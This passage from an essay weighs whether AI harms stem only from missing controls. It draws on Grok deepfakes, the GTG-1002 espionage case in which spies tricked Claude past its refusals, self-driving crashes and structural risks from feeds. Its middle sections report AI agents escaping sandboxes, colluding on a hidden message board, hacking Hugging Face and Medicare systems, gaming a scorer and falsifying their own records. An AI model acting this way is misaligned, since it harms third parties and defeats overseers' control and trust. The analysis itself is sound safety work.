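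Reuters reporters ran a test with fixed requests, which avoids the problem of changing demand. Six men and three women in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, pretended that the person pictured had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, or 82%, between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%.

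The reporters also put identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time.

When the same people made similar requests to each chatbot, the share that produced images ranged from none to four in five. This is stronger evidence than the fall on X, although the test was small and covered only milder requests, since the reporters did not ask for nudity. The apparent improvement between the two batches may not be real, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten if nothing had changed. Across both batches, Grok failed to produce the image 24 times but called the request inappropriate only seven times. Some of the other failures were error messages or pictures of somebody else rather than refusals. The rivals' perfect record may not hold in a longer test. In a later test, Gemini rejected one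 request but eventually generated an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

Reuters could still get these images after the restrictions because it used the chatbot, not the public account. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, while Grok's app and website went on producing sexual images in private. AI Forensics reported that the app and website could produce far more explicit pictures than the account on X, including full nudity, and that on 19 January it was still finding images made with Grok that appeared to show minors. The new controls therefore restricted only one way of using the model. They still had some value, because a picture made in a private chat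 doesn't automatically appear under the victim's post, and the person who requested it has to decide to spread it.

### A misuser with skill and patience

Most people who misused Grok needed no skill, and rival chatbots' safeguards stopped the same kind of request. A determined and capable group is a harder test of safeguards. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes how spies used its model, Claude. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to a group it called GTG-1002. It said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

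The group used Claude Code, a programming agent, to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid harmful work, but the group got round this by lying about who they were and hiding the purpose of the tasks. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while humans chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

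Many security experts doubted parts of this account. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the digital traces that would let others check for the attack, and Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product is powerful, and outsiders had little evidence beyond its word. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second to say that it made thousands in all, often several per second.

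The most common objection concerned Anthropic's claim that AI did 80–90% of the work. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the operation looked like a hybrid in which humans supervised the critical steps. She thought existing software could have achieved similar efficiencies. Anthropic's own report partly supports her, since it found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have login details that did not work, so someone had to check them. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also thought the story was likely overstated, but he was still concerned because off-the-shelf AI makes espionage easier to attempt.

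TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can" when ordinary users had so much trouble getting what they wanted. If he is right, Anthropic exaggerated; otherwise, the safeguards were obstructing honest security researchers while patient spies got past them.

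The dispute over percentages matters less for premise 2 than for forecasts about AI hackers. By all accounts, people decided to spy and picked the victims in the GTG-1002 case, so it was misuse whether the software did 90% of the work or 50%. The dispute would matter if the AI had chosen the targets itself. According to an essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the idea that tools are neutral is appealing partly because there has always been a human behind every tool to praise or blame, and a technology with its own agency would be an exception.

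### How premise 2 fares

Premise 2 is that misuse does serious harm only where proper controls are missing. The Grok case fits this fairly well. The controls were weak, many people suffered, and three competing products refused requests that Grok usually fulfilled. But anyone who cites the case to support premise 2 can't also use the slogan about guns to explain the danger, because if better controls on the tool would have prevented much of the harm, then the tool's behaviour was part of the cause.

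The case also fits Acemoglu's fear about owners. xAI had left the controls weak and tightened them only after a public outcry. Its competitors had shown that refusing such requests was possible, so neither the technology nor the character of X's users had forced xAI to allow them.

GTG-1002 is harder to reconcile with premise 2. Anthropic had trained its model to refuse harmful work and had a team watching for abuse, but the spies still broke into several organisations before the monitoring caught them. If that counts as serious harm, and if Anthropic's account is broadly right, those two controls were not enough. A defender of the premise can propose better ones, such as checking the identity of anyone who asks for help with security testing, but nobody has yet shown that this would stop a group like this one. Removing the model's security skills would also hurt defenders, since Anthropic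 said its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the attack.

We also don't know how much difference Claude made. A state-sponsored group might have broken into the same organisations without it. The monitoring may have prevented further break-ins by ending the campaign.

A usable version of premise 2 therefore has to specify both the controls and which misusers they should stop. Nine reporters with photographs of themselves can test in a few days whether an image editor resists casual abuse. To find out whether a coding agent resists a state-sponsored group, a regulator would have to hire testers with similar skills and give them enough time to keep trying.

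## Accidents: whether good controls can prevent them

Accidents are harder to test for than deliberate misuse. A tester can imitate a fraudster or a spy because they have definite goals, but nobody intends an accident, and the designers may never have imagined it. Under Premise 2, both cause serious harm only where proper controls are missing. Safety researchers debated this claim long before modern AI, mostly in relation to nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control.

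### Two theories of accidents

Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed. A relief valve correctly opened to lower the pressure in the reactor, but then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that it had shut, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that small faults like these will sometimes combine in ways nobody can foresee, and too fast for anyone to work out what is happening.

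On this view, extra controls don't solve the problem, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966 the Fermi reactor near Detroit partly melted after a piece of zirconium that the builders had fitted as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. On the American aircraft carriers they studied, even the most junior sailors on deck could halt flight operations, and had a duty to do so if they saw danger. The researchers credited the good record to habits like this, constant training, overlapping checks and leaders who put safety first.

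Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. Whoever or whatever enforces a safety rule needs a way to act, feedback about what is happening, and an accurate picture of the system. Accidents happen when one of these is missing or wrong. At Three Mile Island, the light gave the operators false feedback, and a light wired to the valve's actual position would have given them correct feedback. Leveson and colleagues also criticise the Berkeley group for treating reliability and safety as the same thing. A part can meet its specification exactly and still cause an accident if the specification is wrong.

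The theories make different predictions about AI. Perrow's theory implies that accidents will concentrate where agents share software and act faster than people can intervene, and that some of the controls will have helped cause them. It implies much less trouble from a chatbot that only answers questions, because a person usually has time to check an answer before acting on it. Leveson's theory and the Berkeley group's imply that investigators will find a specific control that was missing or badly run, and that fixing it will make accidents rarer.

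Finding a missing control after an accident is weak evidence that AI is dangerous only without controls, because people can nearly always identify one in hindsight. The evidence is stronger if people knew about the control beforehand and left it out, and stronger still if accidents fall after they add it. Self-driving cars provide some evidence of both these stronger kinds.

### A fatal crash and 56.7 million miles

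On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found in a 2019 report that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from more than 100 metres away. The software then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

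The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait for one second at that point instead of braking hard, because false alarms had been making the cars brake for no reason. They relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone. If the car had braked at about seven metres per second squared as soon as the software detected the danger, a simple calculation suggests it would have hit at about 15 miles per hour instead of 39.

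The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs.

In Uber's case, two braking systems that each made sense alone did not work together, a problem Perrow would recognise. But the rest of the report fits Leveson's account better. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, supervised its operators poorly and had no adequate way to deal with boredom, a well-known hazard for anyone watching a machine that seldom fails. Engineers already knew about these controls. After the crash, Uber found a way to run both braking systems together, so engineers could fix even the interference between them.

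Waymo's taxis, which run without anyone in the driver's seat, provide evidence about what a better-controlled system can do. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas and on the same types of road. It covers Waymo miles driven through January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

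Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer intersection crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). Across all types of crash, they had 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury, but this figure is much less certain because it rests on only a handful of Waymo crashes. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven types of crash.

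Waymo employees wrote the paper, and they had to estimate how many injuries human drivers never report to the police, which affects the comparison. The insurer Swiss Re also found fewer injuries when it examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles, with 92% fewer bodily injury claims than it would expect from human drivers. Waymo staff helped with that study too. Neither study covers enough miles to show much about deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash over the distance in the Waymo paper.

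These results are strong evidence against the idea that a complex machine in traffic must have frequent serious accidents whatever its makers do. They don't refute Perrow, who never gave a rate, and Waymo has had failures of the kind he described. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars met thousands of dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but as a precaution they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. This made the whole fleet depend on one group of people, and so many requests arrived at once that answers came slowly and cars stood still in the road. Fixes don't always work the first time either. The Austin school district counted at least 19 cases in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus, including some after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it.

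### Bad advice from chatbots

Most AI accidents involve no machinery. A chatbot produces likely text, which can be false. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page describes a $439,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department. Academics reportedly found that the report cited non-existent works and misattributed a court quotation. Deloitte acknowledged limited use of generative AI, corrected the report and refunded part of the fee. The missing control was a person to look up the references, and there was plenty of time for that, as Perrow's theory would predict.

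Sometimes a check takes place but managers overrule it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, then withdrew it three days later. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI admitted releasing the update despite its expert testers' concerns. In Leveson's terms, the feedback existed but didn't change the decision.

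Courts and tribunals have begun to decide who is responsible for such failures. In 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

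The lawsuits over self-harm are far more serious, and much of what people repeat about them is allegation. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an intense and sexualised relationship and failed to protect him. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, though some reports treated the ruling as a verdict on the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

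Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had misused the product by getting around its safeguards. Getting around safeguards in this way is "misuse" only in the broad sense used by product engineers. If the family's account is right, the case is an accident, because neither Adam nor OpenAI was trying to make the chatbot harm anyone.

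Separately from its legal defence, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in longer ones. Such a control is weakest for the people who rely on the chatbot most, though the acknowledgement doesn't establish what happened to Adam Raine. OpenAI later reported that, in its own automated tests on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.

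### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it, an agent acts on its own. In 2026, agents caused accidents that involved no bad advice.

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software, using a set of 898 hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It intended each agent to work alone without reaching the internet. For 198 of the exercises, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before July. Agents stuck on these exercises found a way to leave messages for one another, then reached the internet, and from 11 July ran commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data and some credentials. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

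OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the researchers came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could redact non-public information, and its repair plans were outside the scope of the investigation.

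The models write out their reasoning as they work, so the investigators could read why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises by cheating, but they wrote that an automatic scorer would also check *how* they had got the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly a search for clues about how to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so breaking into another company's servers did not raise the agents' scores.

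Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. The investigators found that agents recognised, in their own words, that the activity was unethical and outside their task. A few refused, and others began to object but carried on after another agent messaged them to continue.

OpenAI's account lists the controls that failed:

- It had not applied the safeguards that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.
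- It had monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they did not run on these evaluations.
- It had tested the sandbox, the sealed computing environment that held the agents, but the sandbox had flaws that nobody knew about.
- A team had seen an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled an outage on 5 July did not know what this meant, and they let the evaluations resume.

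The last item is the opposite of the carrier deck, where anyone who sees danger can stop the work. The agents' activity had caused the outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Leveson's theory easily explains these failures, since the feedback never reached the people with the power to act.

Perrow's theory accounts for a different failure, in which part of the system meant to contain the agents connected them instead. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave their sandboxes access to an internal store of software packages instead of the open internet. That was a reasonable precaution, but all the sandboxes shared the one store, and the agents came to use it to reach each other and to get out. The engineers didn't see the connection until it had done damage.

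### Open networks and an old portal

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude had broken into real organisations, three in total. In each test, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests or monitored the logs during them. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it uses in public products, which it said would have blocked the behaviour.

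The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs against the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. It had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

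The models broke in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and none of them needed advanced skills. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the break-ins.

OpenAI had trouble with the same supplier, Irregular. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a misconfiguration at Irregular let a model attack a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target. Anthropic described the same coincidence in one of its incidents. When two developers use the same supplier, a single mistake by that supplier can defeat the controls of both, and neither developer can take reassurance from the other's clean record.

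In the third case, in June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and texts released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said that the agent had not accessed any personal health records, and the government's early briefings rated the impact as low.

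The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) describes the portal as old, and it was a weak downstream defence. The warning was the slowest control. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australians until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office found out on 19 September, three months after the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

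Delay in disclosing an accident also affects other companies. Once OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, Anthropic found three incidents of its own in two days, the earliest from April. OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, an incident that Fortune (2026) compares closely to the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. An earlier disclosure might have led other developers to check their records sooner.

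The harm in all three cases was modest by the standards of industrial accidents, and nobody reported an injury. The cases matter for premise 2 because of how they happened, and because the same kind of failure could be much worse with a stronger model or a more important target.

### Controls that weaken as the system improves

The acid store worked as an example because acid is passive and doesn't get better at opening locks, so a lock that works this year will work as well next year. People who say that AI is dangerous only without controls usually assume, without saying so, that a control that works on an AI system today will likewise keep working as the system becomes more capable.

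The coverage formula earlier made the same assumption, because it treated the probability of harm given a control as a fixed number. For a sandbox, that probability depends on the skill of the model inside. Suppose one run in 10,000 escapes (an invented figure). A hundred separate runs then have about a 1% chance of at least one escape. If a better model raises the chance per run to one in 1,000, a hundred runs in the same sandbox have nearly a 10% chance. More runs also raise the risk. With the weaker model, 10,000 runs have a 63% chance of at least one escape, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Once the agents could exchange messages, one agent's discovery became available to the rest.

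Capability can also make controls fail together when their designers thought they were independent. Multiplying three chances to get the acid store's residual risk is valid only if careless handling doesn't also break the eye-wash. An agent that takes over the machines its controls run on may defeat several controls at once. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All of the falsification was small in scale and aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people, but a monitor that relies on the same record would receive false information.

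The July repair is the clearest test of the assumption. After the outage, OpenAI's security team blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the software store, which also wiped the message board. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new board. This was an ordinary repair to a known fault, and it lasted a few days at most. The team had not understood the wider problem when it made the repair, so a better-informed repair might have lasted longer. Still, unlike a burst pipe, the agents could look for a way around it.

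The other two cases test the assumption less directly, since the agents found open connections or weak websites that a moderately skilled person could have used. But the agents' capability still turned mistakes into accidents. A chatbot from a few years earlier, in the same misconfigured environment, would probably have failed the exercise and left the connection unused. As agents improve, errors that used to be harmless can cause accidents, so the same care in setting up and maintaining systems gives less protection.

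Waymo's record is only limited evidence that controls will prevent accidents with agents. A more capable driving system is better at avoiding crashes, which is also the purpose of its controls. In the ExploitGym tests, however, capability worked against the controls, because getting past them looked like a way to complete the task.

Capability may sometimes help in agents too. The one Anthropic model that stopped when it identified its target as real was also the newest, though Anthropic warns that three incidents in different conditions are not a controlled comparison. OpenAI's agents worked to falsify records but made little attempt to disguise their written reasoning, so it remained usable as evidence.

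### The case for ordinary repair

Developers can reasonably reply that in each case an identifiable control was off, misconfigured or ignored, and that people can correct all of these faults. Anthropic classes its own incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models roughly followed their instructions but misidentified the environment they were running in. Its remedies are mostly routine: checking every connection, monitoring the logs, stating clearly which targets are out of bounds, and holding suppliers to the same standard.

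OpenAI reports that when it reran ExploitGym with the software and instructions it uses for the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if they had been running in July. It now requires those monitors for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, and it held back its largest planned training run while it worked on security. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the Australian hearing an alarm now sounds when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon said this had allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours.

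The reply is strongest for Anthropic's cases and the Medicare portal, which required no new kind of control. It explains less about the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI traced partly to habits the models had picked up in training, including cheating, persistence at impossible tasks and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. Monitoring makes those habits easier to catch but doesn't remove them. OpenAI is also trying to change the training, for example by rewarding models that stop when a task is broken, but it has not yet shown how well this works.

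Its figures also need some caution. OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from the incident and then found that they would have caught it, which is weaker evidence than catching an incident they had not been adjusted for. The outside investigators did not check either estimate. In New South Wales, the alarm shortened the delay from months to days, but the intrusion still happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. This would let somebody other than the developer test such claims.

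For now, the evidence supports a narrower version of premise 2. Known controls would probably have prevented most of the accidents described here, from the Uber crash to the Medicare breach, so Perrow's pessimism is a poor guide to the typical accident. But a sandbox would need recertifying more often than a car's brake, which an engineer can certify once for a given weight and speed. The sandbox's certificate would have to specify the most capable model that testers had tried inside it and how many copies they had run, and it would expire as soon as the developer put in a stronger model.

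## Harms that are neither misuse nor accident

Every case so far began with someone who meant harm or a system that went wrong. Premise 1 is that AI causes harm only in these two ways. Acemoglu's essay contains a possible exception, in which Corporation X unintentionally damages democracy by enriching itself. The machines work as intended, and the company is only seeking profit.

Bengio and colleagues also list a third group of risks alongside misuse and malfunction. These are systemic risks, which arise when AI spreads widely through society and the economy. They say the three groups overlap and don't cover everything. But listing a third group doesn't show that any serious harm belongs in it.

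### The last step in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that talk of misuse and accident draws attention to the last step before a harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system behaves in an unintended way. The obvious remedies are then to punish the person or fix the system. But a technology can raise the risk much earlier by changing the situation in which people make decisions.

Their historical example is the European railway system in 1914. Train schedules interlocked, so a government that wanted to mobilise its army had to do so quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent interpretation, this helped start and widen a war that governments entered largely out of defensiveness and uncertainty. The trains ran as their designers intended. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example only shows how such a harm could come about.

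AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack by keeping some weapons that would survive it, for instance on submarines. If AI helped a rival find those submarines by sifting sensor data, the country would have a reason to fire first in a crisis, before it lost them, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The software would have worked as intended, and the war might involve no AI at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that it "remains to be seen" how plausible this is.

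They also offer a test, which asks whether the risk would fall much if one person or organisation behaved differently. If it would stay about the same, its cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 skiers cross a slope in a week and each has a 2% chance of starting an avalanche. The chance of at least one avalanche is about 98%, even if one skier stays at home. On a gentler slope, where each skier's chance was one in 10,000, it would be about 2%.

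In the nuclear example, the rival could remove much of the danger by scrapping its tracking software, so one agent's behaviour does matter. The case looks structural under the test only if one asks what a different leader in the same position would do, since that leader would feel the same pressure to keep the software. The test also fits some cases of misuse. Stopping one email fraudster among thousands would barely reduce fraud, but fraud is still misuse.

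*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate category. Uber's fatal crash can be an accident and also have structural causes, such as pressure to compete. Only cases with no malice and no malfunction count against premise 1. The essay's possible cases include the nuclear example, privacy that erodes because AI makes surveillance more rewarding, and monopolies that grow because AI favours large companies.

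*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan, Dafoe and colleagues, defines a harm as structural if it arises among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's goals or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. The paper leaves structural risks out of its safety plan, partly because an AI developer can rarely fix them without new norms or institutions.

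AI systems can cause this kind of harm by interacting with each other. Suppose a thousand investment funds each use an agent that sells shares when the price drops by 2%. A small dip makes a few agents sell, which pushes the price down and makes the others sell too. Every agent follows its instructions exactly, and correcting one would leave 999 to cause the same crash. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes the general point that "individually aligned agents can participate in harmful collective dynamics," where "aligned" means pursuing the goals their developers intended. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the problem, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that most AI safety research looks at a single system.

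### Is a known side effect an accident?

If every intended harm counts as "misuse" and every unintended harm counts as an "accident", premise 1 is true by definition, whatever AI does. A defender of premise 1 could use these definitions to call the market crash an accident, because nobody wanted it.

Calling these harms "accidents" or "misuse" may mislead people. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected that "accident" makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable, while "misuse" suggests that someone set out to do harm. He was writing about risks to human survival, and he thought most of them fit neither term, because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world but many people will accept a little extra risk to everybody in return for a large benefit to themselves. Steven Byrnes replied that people need some way to distinguish an AI disaster that the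 developers wanted from one they didn't. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident".

Krueger had also complained that the word "accident" absolves developers of responsibility. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, disagreed in a comment on the same essay, pointing out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought it was the word "structural" that suggested nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives pushing them to be less careful. He said his main objection was to treating misuse and accident as the only two options.

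Shah seems right about blame, since investigators often hold people responsible for accidents, as they did after the Uber crash. But he doesn't address Krueger's remark about side effects, which concerns what people knew in advance. Premise 1 depends on a further distinction between a system that *behaves* in a way nobody intended and one that behaves as intended but has a *result* nobody intended. The Boeing aircraft are an example of the first, but the selling agents did exactly what their owners had told them to do, so the crash they caused is not an accident in the narrower and more useful sense of the word.

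### A feed that works as designed

Social media feeds are a real example of the same problem. A ranking algorithm predicts which posts each user will engage with and shows those first. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. The company wants people to stay on the site, and nobody needs to break a law.

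In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The users rated the tweets in random order. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Users felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets, and they did not prefer the political tweets it had picked.

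Lasting effects are harder to find. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of the same network, by then renamed X, to a ranked or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the 4,965 who finished, people who switched to the ranked feed used X more than those who stayed on the chronological feed, and their views became more conservative. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who had stayed. But they showed no significant change in party loyalty or in hostility to the other party. The resentment that Milli and colleagues measured right after each tweet may fade.

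A shift towards conservative opinions isn't harmful in itself, and neither is a shift the other way. The harm in this case may therefore be small, and the case is more useful for testing the categories of misuse and accident than for judging how dangerous AI is.

Twitter's feed isn't a case of misuse, because the company wants attention, not hostility. Whether it is an accident depends on what the company was trying to do. Shah and colleagues describe a common fault in which developers reward a system for something that differs from what they really want. If Twitter wanted to show people tweets they would value, and used engagement as a rough substitute, then its algorithm had this fault and the hostility was accidental. But the algorithm worked as intended if Twitter only wanted engagement.

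What the company knows matters as well. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five levels of responsibility from law:

| Level | What the person intended or knew |
|---|---|
| Intent | Meant to cause the harm |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of the harm |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance |
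| Accident | Could not have been expected to know |

Before anyone had studied ranked feeds, their side effects might have belonged in the bottom row. A company that reads the research and changes nothing is at least reckless, even though its software behaves as it did before. On this scale, "accident" describes the company's state of mind and gives little information about the AI.

By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the hostility on X is a design choice if one considers only that site, but looks more like the steep slope if one considers the whole industry. X could reduce it. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, there was less anger and hostility, though possibly more that agreed with the users' existing opinions. But changing alone may be expensive. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment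 during the 2020 US election in which moving people to chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram substantially cut the time they spent there. If the lost time goes to rivals whose feeds still maximise engagement, one company's restraint protects fewer people than it seems to.

### Counting laws and treaties as controls

The defender can give up premise 1 and still argue that AI is dangerous only without controls, by counting legal measures such as regulation, competition law and treaties as controls. On this view, structural harms happen where those controls are missing, just as misuse and accidents are supposed to.

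Such controls exist. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) discusses two European Union laws, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, as attempts to reduce this kind of risk, including risk from recommendation algorithms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. They saw these as proof that nations can sometimes hold off a technology's destabilising effects, at least for a while.

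Some expert opinion also supports the reply. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 how likely various AI risks were to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts rated two largely structural risks among the five most severe.

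| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with pragmatic, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
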